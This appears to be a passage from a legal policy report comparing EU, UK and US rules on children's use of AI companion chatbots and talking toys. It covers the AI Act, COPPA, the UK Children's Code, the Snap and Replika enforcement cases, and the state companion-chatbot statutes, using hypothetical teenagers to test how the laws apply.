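The AI Act applies to AI systems in any kind of service, so it also covers standalone chatbots and AI toys. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* describes the DSA as a layer of oversight for OpenAI on top of the AI Act. For many smaller chatbots, the AI Act matters more than the DSA.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI. Providers can leave out the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. A four-year-old with a talking toy bear does not meet that standard, and under the Act's preamble, providers should take age into account when a system is meant for children.

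The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, but Article 50 does not require the provider to repeat it. The notice does more to prevent deception than attachment. Sam could have known from the first day that his companion was software and still come to prefer it to his friends.

Article 5 bans some AI practices outright and has applied since 2 February 2025. One ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. Another is more directly relevant to children. It applies if:

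- an AI system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation;
- it does so with the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting that person's behaviour;
- the distortion causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator does not have to prove that anybody meant to harm the child, because an effect is enough. This avoids the problem of intention that weakens the UK's rules on illegal content. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it gave the example of a toy with a voice assistant that encourages dangerous behaviour in minors.

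Sam's case would be harder. His withdrawal from friends and loss of sleep might amount to significant harm, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot contributed to it and that the system exploited his age. A companion that told every user it would always be there would arguably not be exploiting anyone's age. The regulator would have a stronger case if the company had found that teenagers were more likely to stay when the chatbot seemed sad, and had kept that behaviour. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for most companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

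The AI Act imposes little on companion chatbots beyond the notice and the ban. It does not list companionship as a high-risk use, so the provider of a standalone companion generally does not have the fuller risk-management duties that come with that status.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The Commission plans to address some of the remaining problems through its proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Consumer law applies to businesses that deal with consumers, whether or not they are intermediaries, so the Act could apply to a standalone companion chatbot that the DSA does not cover.

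The EU has not settled how it will treat AI companions. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. It also urged the Commission to use the Digital Fairness Act against persuasive technologies. A minimum age would keep younger children away from AI companions, and rules on addictive design would change the companions that older teenagers use.

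The Commission held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year. Companies normally get more time after that to comply.

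## Chatbots as services that collect children's data: COPPA and the UK Children's Code

Most of the Digital Services Act does not apply to a standalone chatbot or a talking toy, because neither spreads anything to the public. Data protection law has no such requirement. A chatbot must receive a child's words to answer her, and the company must store some of them for the chatbot to remember her later. COPPA in the United States and the Children's Code in the UK therefore cover many chatbots that online safety laws miss. Their scope depends on who uses a service and what information it collects, regardless of whether users can meet one another there.

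### When COPPA applies

The current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, published in the eCFR, covers a commercial service that collects personal information from children under 13 if all or part of the service is "directed to children" or the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's information.

Personal information includes a child's name, photograph, voice recording, and persistent identifiers such as a device's serial number. It also includes anything she tells the company about herself or her parents, once the company combines it with an identifier. For example, if a nine-year-old types that her father has lost his job and the company stores the message under her account, the message is personal information. Prompting a child to submit information also counts as collecting it, so the chatbot collects more if it asks her how her father is taking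 the news.

To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers its subject matter, language, music, animated characters and advertising, along with evidence about its audience. In 2025 it added examples of such evidence, including marketing plans, users' reviews and the ages of people who use similar services. If many children use one character app, that could count as evidence that a similar app is directed to children. But the FTC confirmed in the notice that accompanied the changes, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), that a service can be suitable for children without being directed to them.

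If a service attracts children but they are not its main audience, the company may ask users' ages, in a neutral way that does not encourage lying, and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. Several groups wanted stronger checks than a user's own word, but the FTC declined to require them because it lacked evidence about their benefits and burdens.

### Consent, deletion and AI training

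COPPA requires parental consent, with some exceptions. When consent is required, the company must first tell the parent what it collects and use a reasonable method to check that the person consenting is the parent, such as a card transaction, an identity document or a video call with trained staff. Parents can later see what the company holds, have it deleted and refuse further collection.

The 2025 amendments to the COPPA Rule took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. Companies may not keep children's information indefinitely and must now publish a policy that states why they need it and when they will delete it. Voiceprints and other biometric identifiers now count as personal information. According to the FTC announcement, the amendments also require opt-in consent for targeted advertising.

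The most important change for chatbots is that companies must let parents accept the collection of their child's data but refuse its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC wrote that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral, so they require separate consent.

A provider that trains its own model on its users' conversations does not disclose them to a third party by doing so. It still needs a parent's consent to that use, but the COPPA Rule does not require it to let parents consent to training separately. A parent who wants the chatbot's homework help without the training may therefore have to accept both or refuse both. When an advertising trade body asked about keeping children's data to improve products, the FTC replied that a company could do so if it stated the purpose, the business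 need and when it would delete the data.

Deletion is harder once a company has trained a model on the data. Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, points out that the FTC did not explain what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training, how the deletion duty applies to training data, or whether the consent requirement covers training on data collected before the amendments.

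The COPPA regulation defines deletion as removing information so that the company cannot retrieve it in the normal course of business. A company could argue that no employee can look up a child's message among a model's billions of numerical settings. However, models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, which resembles retrieval. A 2022 settlement also provides a precedent for a harsher remedy. The company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms it had built with data allegedly collected from children without parental consent.

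In 2025 the maximum COPPA penalty was $53,088 per violation, and a service with many child users can commit many violations. Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* describes one of the largest COPPA recoveries, which resolved claims that TikTok had illegally collected data from children under 13.

### The UK Children's Code

The Children's Code covers online services that under-18s are "likely" to access. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, interprets "likely" as more probable than not. The code can apply even if a company doesn't aim its service at children or know that any particular user is a child. Since most UK children now use chatbots, the provider of a popular general-purpose chatbot would struggle to argue that children are unlikely to use it.

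The Code excludes preventive and counselling services, so it might not cover a specialised counselling chatbot. It should still cover a companion chatbot that merely promises to improve its users' wellbeing.

The Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to write the Code, and companies have had to follow it since September 2021. Departing from the Code does not automatically break the law. But the ICO and the courts must take the Code into account where relevant, and a company that ignores it will struggle to show that it complied with the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Breaching the UK GDPR can lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened the Code's position by adding to the UK GDPR a duty to consider how best to protect and support children when designing such services.

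Five of the 15 standards matter most for chatbots. The table's last column lists possible applications, most of which the ICO has not tested.

| Standard | What it requires | Possible application to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Make the child's best interests a primary consideration in designing the service | Consider whether a lonely child benefits from a character that remembers her secrets |
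| Detrimental use | Do not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing | Do not use what a boy has confided to keep him talking past midnight |
| Default settings | Start with high privacy unless there is a compelling reason not to | Leave long-term memory and training on chats switched off |
| Nudge techniques | Do not lead children to give unnecessary data or weaken their privacy | Do not let a character plead for a photograph |
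| Connected toys | Build in effective tools for following the Code | Fit a light that shows when the toy is recording |

The Children's Code standard on nudge techniques mainly concerns data and privacy settings, so a chatbot character that begs a child not to log off may not breach it. The standard on detrimental use is more likely to cover this, because in explaining it the ICO tells companies not to use personal data to give children an incentive to stay engaged.

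### The talking toy

COPPA and the Children's Code both plainly cover the talking toy, which is aimed at small children and records their voices. Under COPPA, the main uncertainty is whether the manufacturer needs a parent's consent. It does not if the only personal information it collects is a recording of the child's voice, and it uses the recording only to answer the child's request, does not disclose it, and deletes it immediately afterwards.

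A toy that deletes everything after each answer might meet these conditions, but one that greets a girl by name the next morning would not, because it has kept other information about her. Even the first toy might not qualify if it sends its serial number with each recording, because a serial number can be personal information and the exception, read literally, allows none besides the voice.

The manufacturer may well send the recordings to another company's model. This need not count as disclosure if the other company only helps to run the toy. If that company also trained its own models on the recordings, it would be a third party, and the manufacturer would need separate parental consent. Companies can also be pursued for keeping children's recordings too long. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle claims that included keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely.

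The UK Code relies less on parental permission, because UK law lets companies use data on several legal grounds besides consent. Under the Code, the manufacturer should explain how the toy uses data when the parent buys it and sets it up, allow for several children using it, and avoid recording when nobody is playing. These measures would protect a family's privacy well but would not stop the toy from telling a four-year-old to keep secrets.

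### An assistant that bars under-13s in its terms

Suppose a ten-year-old gives a false birth year to open an account with a general-purpose assistant whose terms exclude children under 13. The assistant is not directed to children, so COPPA applies to her data only if the company has actual knowledge of her age. The regulation does not define actual knowledge, but the FTC has long accepted that a company has it when a user enters an age or school year that shows the user is under 13, or when a worried parent contacts the company.

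A child may reveal her age to a chatbot, perhaps by asking for help with her fourth-grade fractions. It is unclear whether the company has actual knowledge of her age if its software has processed the message but no employee has read it. A company that used software to estimate users' ages would find it harder to deny knowledge than one that did not. COPPA therefore perversely gives a general service some reason not to find out whether its users are children.

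The company has much less room to avoid the UK Code, which protects the 13- to 17-year-olds it admits and so applies whatever its terms say about younger children. Under the Code, the company should either establish users' ages with certainty appropriate to the risks or give all users the protections meant for children. It should also enforce its own published rules, including age limits. Internet Matters found many 9- to 12-year-olds using chatbots, which suggests that an age limit in the terms achieves little by itself.

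The other test products raise fewer difficulties. A standalone chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act because its conversations are private, but that makes no difference under COPPA or the Code. A character app might have a section of cartoon characters that COPPA treats as directed to children even if the rest of the app is not. For an in-app character, COPPA protects users whom the network knows to be under 13, while the Code also protects teenagers.

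### Snapchat's My AI

The ICO applied this approach to a chatbot when it investigated Snap's My AI. Snap launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. From the start of March until the wider launch, about 35% of the chatbot's average daily users were aged 13 to 17. UK law requires a company to assess the impact of high-risk data processing before starting it, and to consult the ICO if a high risk would remain despite the company's protective measures.

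On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over its chatbot, My AI. It provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of the technology, particularly to children (ICO, 2023). The proposed order would have required Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had approved a new assessment, in effect switching the chatbot off for them.

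The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) reports that Snap's first four assessments rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high and marked it "accepted", yet Snap had not consulted the ICO. Snap explained that its staff had meant to record a medium risk and had carried the mistake from one version to the next. The ICO observed that a supposedly rigorous process had missed an important error four times, but it accepted the explanation, which a senior executive supported in a signed witness statement.

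Snap submitted a fifth assessment on 22 November 2023. It identified seven risks, including that teenagers might rely too much on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. It also examined My AI against each of the Code's 15 standards. As one protection, Snap told the model whether a user was under 18, based on the lower of the user's declared age and the age Snap had inferred. During the investigation, Snap also rewrote the notice users see when they first open My AI and gave parents a way to switch the chatbot off.

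The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an order. It decided that the fifth assessment met the legal requirements and that Snap had not broken its duty to consult. It made no finding on whether My AI complied with data protection law more generally.

Even where Snap's assessment discussed a relevant question, the ICO often declined to say whether the answer was correct. Snap had concluded that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with a traditional search service, although one of its internal documents described the chatbot as an "AI best friend". The ICO treated Snap's conclusion as evidence that the company had considered the matter, but did not decide whether the conclusion was reasonable. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told other companies to deal with the risks of generative AI before releasing their products.

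### Replika in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further against Replika, which its American maker, Luka, markets as a "virtual friend". According to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025), the Garante ordered Luka to suspend Replika in Italy in February 2023, citing specific risks to children. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million under the EU's GDPR, from which the UK GDPR derives.

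Luka had declared that minors could not use Replika, but until February 2023 it had no way to check users' ages, at registration or later. It had also failed to identify a legal basis for processing users' data. Digital Policy Alert adds that Luka had not assessed the risks of processing minors' data, and that its privacy policy was available only in English. According to EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, the age checks Luka introduced after the suspension were still deficient when the Garante imposed the fine. The regulator's press release, Garante's *AI*, mentions a pending court challenge and a new inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

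The case should worry providers that exclude children only in their terms. It also shows that a data regulator can move quickly against a chatbot. The Garante first acted partly because it was concerned that Replika's replies were unsuitable for children, but it fined Luka for violations concerning transparency, age checks and the legal basis for using data. It did not need to find that a particular reply had harmed a child.

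### The FTC's orders and proposals in Congress

On 11 September 2025 the FTC began an inquiry into chatbots that children and teenagers use as companions. *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that the agency sent letters to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. The letters were orders under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the FTC demand information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law.

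The orders covered how the companies evaluate and limit harm to young users, as well as what they do with personal information, so the inquiry was broader than COPPA in both subject and age range. The FTC appears not to have published a report yet. Its similar study of social media and video companies took nearly four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the report in September 2024.

State governments have been quicker to sue. In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan describes coordinated lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states sued under laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Their choice of consumer law suggests that a claim about data collection would have covered little of their complaint.

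In August 2026, the COPPA regulation still defined a child as someone under 13, which leaves out teenagers who use companion chatbots, including Sam, who is 14. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed COPPA 2.0, a bill that would extend protection to teenagers under 17.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has criticized another federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, for imposing one approach to parenting on all families (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). Laws that rely on parents have a weakness, because some teenagers turn to a chatbot to talk about problems they are having with their parents.

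Ambrose (2026) takes a more favourable view of parental controls. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose recommends them alongside transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose also argues that many bills merely copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and blanket bans.

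### Lawful data and harmful replies

A chatbot can handle a child's data lawfully and still harm her. Suppose a provider obtains proper consent from the father of an 11-year-old girl, secures her conversations, deletes them after 30 days and never uses them for training. Its chatbot then gives her a plan for living on 400 calories a day. The provider may still have complied with COPPA, because none of COPPA's duties concerns the plan. Her father agreed to the collection of her messages, but he could not have known how the chatbot would reply.

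In 2024 the FTC proposed using COPPA to restrict one design practice, prompting children to use a service. COPPA has an exception that lets a company use a child's contact details without parental consent to respond more than once to the child's specific request. The proposal would have barred companies from using this exception to send such prompts, for example through push notifications. Most commenters opposed the proposal. The FTC dropped it in 2025 because it found some of the objections based on the COPPA statute and on free speech persuasive, though it remained "deeply concerned" about such techniques.

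The FTC had also asked whether it should regulate other ways of keeping children engaged. One non-profit named AI chatbots as one. The FTC took no action, saying that it had received few comments and that the suggestions were varied and general.

The UK Code is a better answer to the objection because its best-interests standard applies to the design of a service. A chatbot uses a child's earlier messages to compose each answer, and those messages are personal data if the company can link them to the child. A companion that uses what Sam has said about his friends to make staying at home more attractive is using his data. The standards on best interests and detrimental use could therefore apply even though every message seems kind.

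On this argument, data protection law suits gradual, personal harm better than content law does. It suits the case of the diet plan less well, because the chatbot might give the same plan to anyone who asked, and the harm would have little to do with what the company knew about the girl.

Data protection law covers more than privacy. In the Snap decision, the ICO said that an impact assessment must consider people's rights and freedoms generally, including any harm that the processing may cause. Snap treated loneliness as a risk of processing teenagers' data. But the ICO can enforce the Code only through data protection law. In Sam's case, it would have to show, for instance, that the company had used his data unfairly or had failed to assess the risk. The standard on detrimental use also depends on evidence that a practice harms children, and such evidence is still limited for companion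 chatbots.

In the My AI case, the ICO decided that the risk assessment, which listed dangers to teenagers and covered all 15 standards, was adequate. It did not rule on whether a chatbot that most users could not remove from the top of their chat list was in a teenager's best interests. Its £12.7 million fine against TikTok in 2023 also concerned data, mainly that of children under 13 who had used the service without parental permission.

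The parental switch and the clearer notice suggest that scrutiny of an assessment can improve a product. My AI's replies were still unreliable, however. Internet Matters obtained explicit sexual advice from it in 2025, the year after the ICO closed the case. The text of the Code does cover design, but the ICO has not yet established this by enforcing the Code against a chatbot.

Data rules still address what happens to a child's confidences after a conversation, a danger that rules on content and contact mostly overlook. Character Technologies is now in bankruptcy, and the conversations it holds could pass to a buyer. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general have asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale. The records include children's private chats, and users have told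 the characters about their mental health and relationships. The attorneys general also fear that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' use.

COPPA would require a chatbot company to get separate parental consent before selling the chats of a child under 13 to a third party, though a buyer of the whole business might argue that it had become the new operator rather than a third party. COPPA does not require parental consent to sell a 15-year-old's chats.

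## Companion chatbots as a separate legal category in US states

COPPA does little about a child's attachment to an AI character, whatever the child's age. In 2025, New York and California passed laws that treat companion chatbots as a separate category. Their scope depends on whether a chatbot can act as a friend or partner, not on whether other users can see its replies, whether it searches the web or what data the company collects. The laws therefore cover the private, one-to-one conversations that often fall outside the UK's Online Safety Act.

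### The New York and California definitions

New York's law on "AI companions" took effect on 5 November 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these criteria with "and", so a system must meet all three to qualify. The simulated relationship can be a friendship as well as a romance.

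California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship.

| Element | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
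| Memory of earlier talks | Required | Not mentioned, though a relationship is hard to sustain without it |
| Unprompted emotional questions | Required | Not mentioned |
| Ability to meet social needs | Not mentioned | Required |
| Sustained relationship | The system must be designed to simulate one | The system must be able to sustain one across several interactions |
| Customer service | Excluded if this is the system's only use | Excluded if this is the bot's only use |
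| Research and productivity | Excluded if the system is primarily designed and marketed for this | Excluded if the bot is used only for this |
| Video games | No exclusion | Excluded if the bot keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or unrelated topics |
| Voice assistants | No exclusion | Excluded if the device is a stand-alone speaker that does not sustain a relationship and is unlikely to stir the user's emotions |

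California's definition is slightly broader because it does not require a chatbot to have memory or ask unprompted questions, according to *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

The condition about questions matters because a provider can easily avoid meeting it. Sam's companion never asked about his feelings unprompted. If it always behaved like that, New York's law would not cover it, and its provider would not need a procedure there for users who mention suicide. California's law would still cover the companion.

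The word "designed" in New York's law is also ambiguous. A company could argue that it set out to build a general assistant and that the friendly questions are a by-product of training. A court would have to decide whether "designed" refers to the company's aim or to how the finished product works.

### Duties and enforcement

Both laws place their duties on the "operator", here the provider. New York's law gives adults and children the same protection. A provider may not offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. The provider must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice must appear at the start of a conversation, where it need not appear more than once a day, and at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

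California requires a protocol too, which must also aim to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The provider must publish the details. It must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that they are interacting with AI;
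- remind the user at least every three hours, by default, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct.

From July 2027 the provider must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it has made.

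The extra duties depend on whether the provider knows the user is a minor, so they may not cover a 14-year-old who enters a false birth year. The crisis protocol would still apply.

The two states enforce their laws differently. In New York, only the attorney general can sue, for a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 per day of violation, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Under California's SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 243 does not specify whether each missed reminder is a separate violation. If it is, a provider that missed 30 could owe one injured user $30,000.

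Neither California's law nor New York's would have helped Sam much. Peart and colleagues point out that both protocols respond only to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not to distress that emerges indirectly and gradually, as Sam's did. If he chatted for an hour each evening, he would never reach California's three-hour reminder, and he would already know what was in New York's daily notice. Both states have since gone further, with laws signed in autumn 2026 on particular chatbot features.

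### Marketing, capability and use

Legislators can define a companion chatbot by how a company markets it, what it can do, or how people use it. The definition determines which companies have legal duties, and each option has a different weakness.

A marketing test covers products that a company presents as companions. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) finds a version of this test in the GUARD Act, a federal bill that focuses on whether a company designed or marketed a system to simulate companionship. Companies can easily tell whether such a test covers them, but they can also avoid it by rewriting their advertisements, unless the product's design still shows that it is meant as a companion.

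A capability test like California's is harder to avoid. Its weakness is breadth, because almost any chatbot built on a modern language model can hold a warm conversation and, if the provider gives it a memory, resume it the next day. The think tank classes New York's law separately, as based on behaviour, because a system must actually do certain things to be covered, not just be able to do them.

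A use test would classify a chatbot by the role it plays in a user's life. None of these statutes relies mainly on such a test, but the definition that Knox and colleagues use comes close because it disregards the designer's intent. There is evidence that a chatbot's marketing is a poor guide to how people use it. In a survey of 2,000 UK adults cited by Peart and colleagues, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health, and two thirds of those had used a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated app. Teenagers may use chatbots differently, but they have access to the same assistants.

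The table applies these tests to the five test products and to a homework assistant that a lonely 15-year-old, Leah, treats as a friend. The results for the two statutes are predictions, not court rulings.

| Product | Marketing test | California's capability test | New York's behaviour test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search assistant | Outside | Probably covered if it remembers users | Probably outside, as a research tool | Covered when a child confides in it |
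| Standalone chatbot | Depends on the advertising | Covered if it can keep up a relationship | Covered if it meets all three conditions | Covered when a child returns for company |
| Character app | Covered if sold as company, less clearly if sold as storytelling | Covered | Covered if its characters meet all three conditions | Covered when a child grows attached to a character |
| In-app character | Depends on how the network presents it | Covered | Covered if it meets all three conditions | Covered when a child treats it as a friend |
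| Talking toy | Covered if the box promises a friend | Covered if it remembers the child | Covered if it meets all three conditions | Covered for many small children |
| Homework assistant | Outside | Probably covered if it chats freely | Probably outside | Covered for Leah, but not for most of her classmates |

Whether a product is excluded can depend on small details. California exempts voice assistants, but a talking teddy bear that greets a girl by name and tells her it missed her would not qualify, because it sustains a relationship with her and stirs her emotions. Knox and colleagues report that Curio already sells stuffed animals that use a language model to talk to children as young as three. A test based on how a product is used works oddly for these toys, since small children also befriend ordinary teddy bears.

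Leah's case is harder because her assistant helps with algebra and remembers which topics she finds difficult, but will also chat about anything. After telling it one evening that she eats lunch alone, she soon starts opening it mainly to talk. In New York, the provider could rely on the exclusion for systems primarily designed and marketed for research or efficiency, even if the assistant asked about her lunch every day. California's similar exclusion applies only to a bot that is "used only for" the listed purposes, and Leah does not use hers only for algebra. California's capability test therefore also depends slightly on how a bot is used, perhaps unintentionally.

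Washington's 2026 law exempts narrowly tailored educational tools, but only if they do not provide open-ended conversational companionship, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026). A company that makes a study assistant can therefore limit it to schoolwork or accept the duties that apply to companion chatbots. The advantage of this approach is that the company knows which rules apply before a student opens the app.

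A test based purely on use would not give the company that certainty, because the assistant would become a companion for Leah at some point in October and the company could discover this only by examining her conversations. A more workable test would be based on users as a whole, much as the FTC considers evidence about a service's audience under COPPA. If a provider's own records showed that a substantial share of its teenage users turned to its tutor for companionship, the provider would have to treat the tutor as a companion chatbot.

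### How other states drew the line in 2026

By June 2026, 11 states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Hawaii's governor has since signed another, which the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists as enacted. Democrats and Republicans introduced nearly equal numbers of chatbot bills.

Washington's definition of a companion chatbot resembles California's, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes, but omits the phrase about social needs. Oregon's is closer to New York's, because it covers only chatbots that remember users, start emotional conversations and continue personal ones. The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* argues that neither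 law clearly separates a companion from a customer service bot that remembers its customers.

Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska chose a broader test that does not require companionship. Colorado's law, also effective from January 2027, covers an AI system that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Leah's assistant could therefore be covered without being a companion, though its provider could argue that it primarily teaches algebra.

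Exemptions can make these laws much narrower. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined similar bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have let companies such as Meta and Google avoid the rules for popular products. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. Legislatures later amended some of the bills, and Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill. But MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that most of the enacted laws exempt virtual assistants and AI features embedded in video games or other software.

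For an in-app character, such an exemption reverses the EU position, under which a chatbot is covered by the child safety guidelines because it is part of a social network. The exemption is also hard to justify by risk, because a child who already uses a social network regularly is more likely to encounter its chatbot than to download a separate companion. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported in September that technology companies were still seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

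States also differ on when a provider must treat a user as a child. California requires actual knowledge. Washington's law also applies when a chatbot is directed to children, and Oregon's applies when the provider has reason to believe a user is a minor. A 14-year-old who lied about her birth year but keeps mentioning her eighth-grade teacher would probably get Oregon's protections. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group quoted in Transformer, objects that duties based on such inferences push companies to verify ages or collect more data. However, providers already have some of that data in users' conversations.

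Oregon, like California, lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages. Washington allows private suits under its consumer protection law but sets no fixed sum. Most other bills introduced in 2026 relied mainly on state attorneys general for enforcement. A critic told Transformer that attorneys general may lack the staff to enforce these laws. Business groups have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous claims.

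### Federal bills

Congress has considered several bills on children and chatbots. The strictest, Republican senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 30 April 2026. According to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. Civil liberties groups call its language too broad, as The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports.

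The House of Representatives has passed a much milder measure, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The children's online safety package passed by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). It has no clause overriding state AI laws, but a coalition of 44 attorneys general warned that it could still limit stronger state protections.

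Senators prefer their own package to the House's. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators consider the House package "toothless". *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that on 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced bills that would require AI companies to add privacy safeguards and "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. The bills include the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act.

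Two more bipartisan proposals came in the summer. The SAFE KIDS Act would set up a federal framework for chatbot safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed banning chatbots from romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

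None of these bills had become law as of late August, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker. Any bill that both chambers have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Is a separate category worth having?

A separate category avoids several problems with the older laws. The provider has duties before anyone is hurt, and it needs a crisis protocol regardless of what anyone intended the chatbot to write. The law also does not have to treat a model's reply as if it came from another user. Ambrose criticises much of the new legislation in an August 2026 report but does not object to defining chatbots, and asks for clear and distinct definitions with exemptions.

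Ambrose's report counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. It also opposes the age checks and bans that legislators have copied from social media rules, along with content restrictions, warning labels and mandatory time limits.

The number of bills makes the first problem look bigger than it is, because most of those bills have not become law. Eichen and Leong find the laws that passed "more alike than they are different", because these laws share a short list of duties towards all users and a longer one towards minors. MultiState also sees an emerging consensus. Where the details differ, a company can often follow the strictest version everywhere. For example, California requires reminders to minors every three hours and Washington every hour, so an hourly reminder that includes California's suggestion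 to take a break would satisfy both.

This reply works less well for differences in scope, which Eichen and Leong consider the most consequential variation between the laws. Engine, arguing on behalf of startups, complains in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. For the small company behind Leah's assistant, adding an hourly reminder is cheap, but finding out in which states the assistant counts as a companion chatbot could take a lawyer a lot of time. The answer might also change when the company gives the assistant a memory.

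Industry groups disagree about which definition is better. In 2025 the head of the Chamber of Progress wrote of a California bill, AB 1064, that "You'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition", according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. But that definition, reproduced by Washington's state technology agency, WaTech (2025), required the same three elements as New York's. A year later the California Broadband & Video Association objected that SB 243's definition was too broad and recommended New York's instead, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The association's reading seems better, because many AI tools never generate unprompted questions about a user's feelings.

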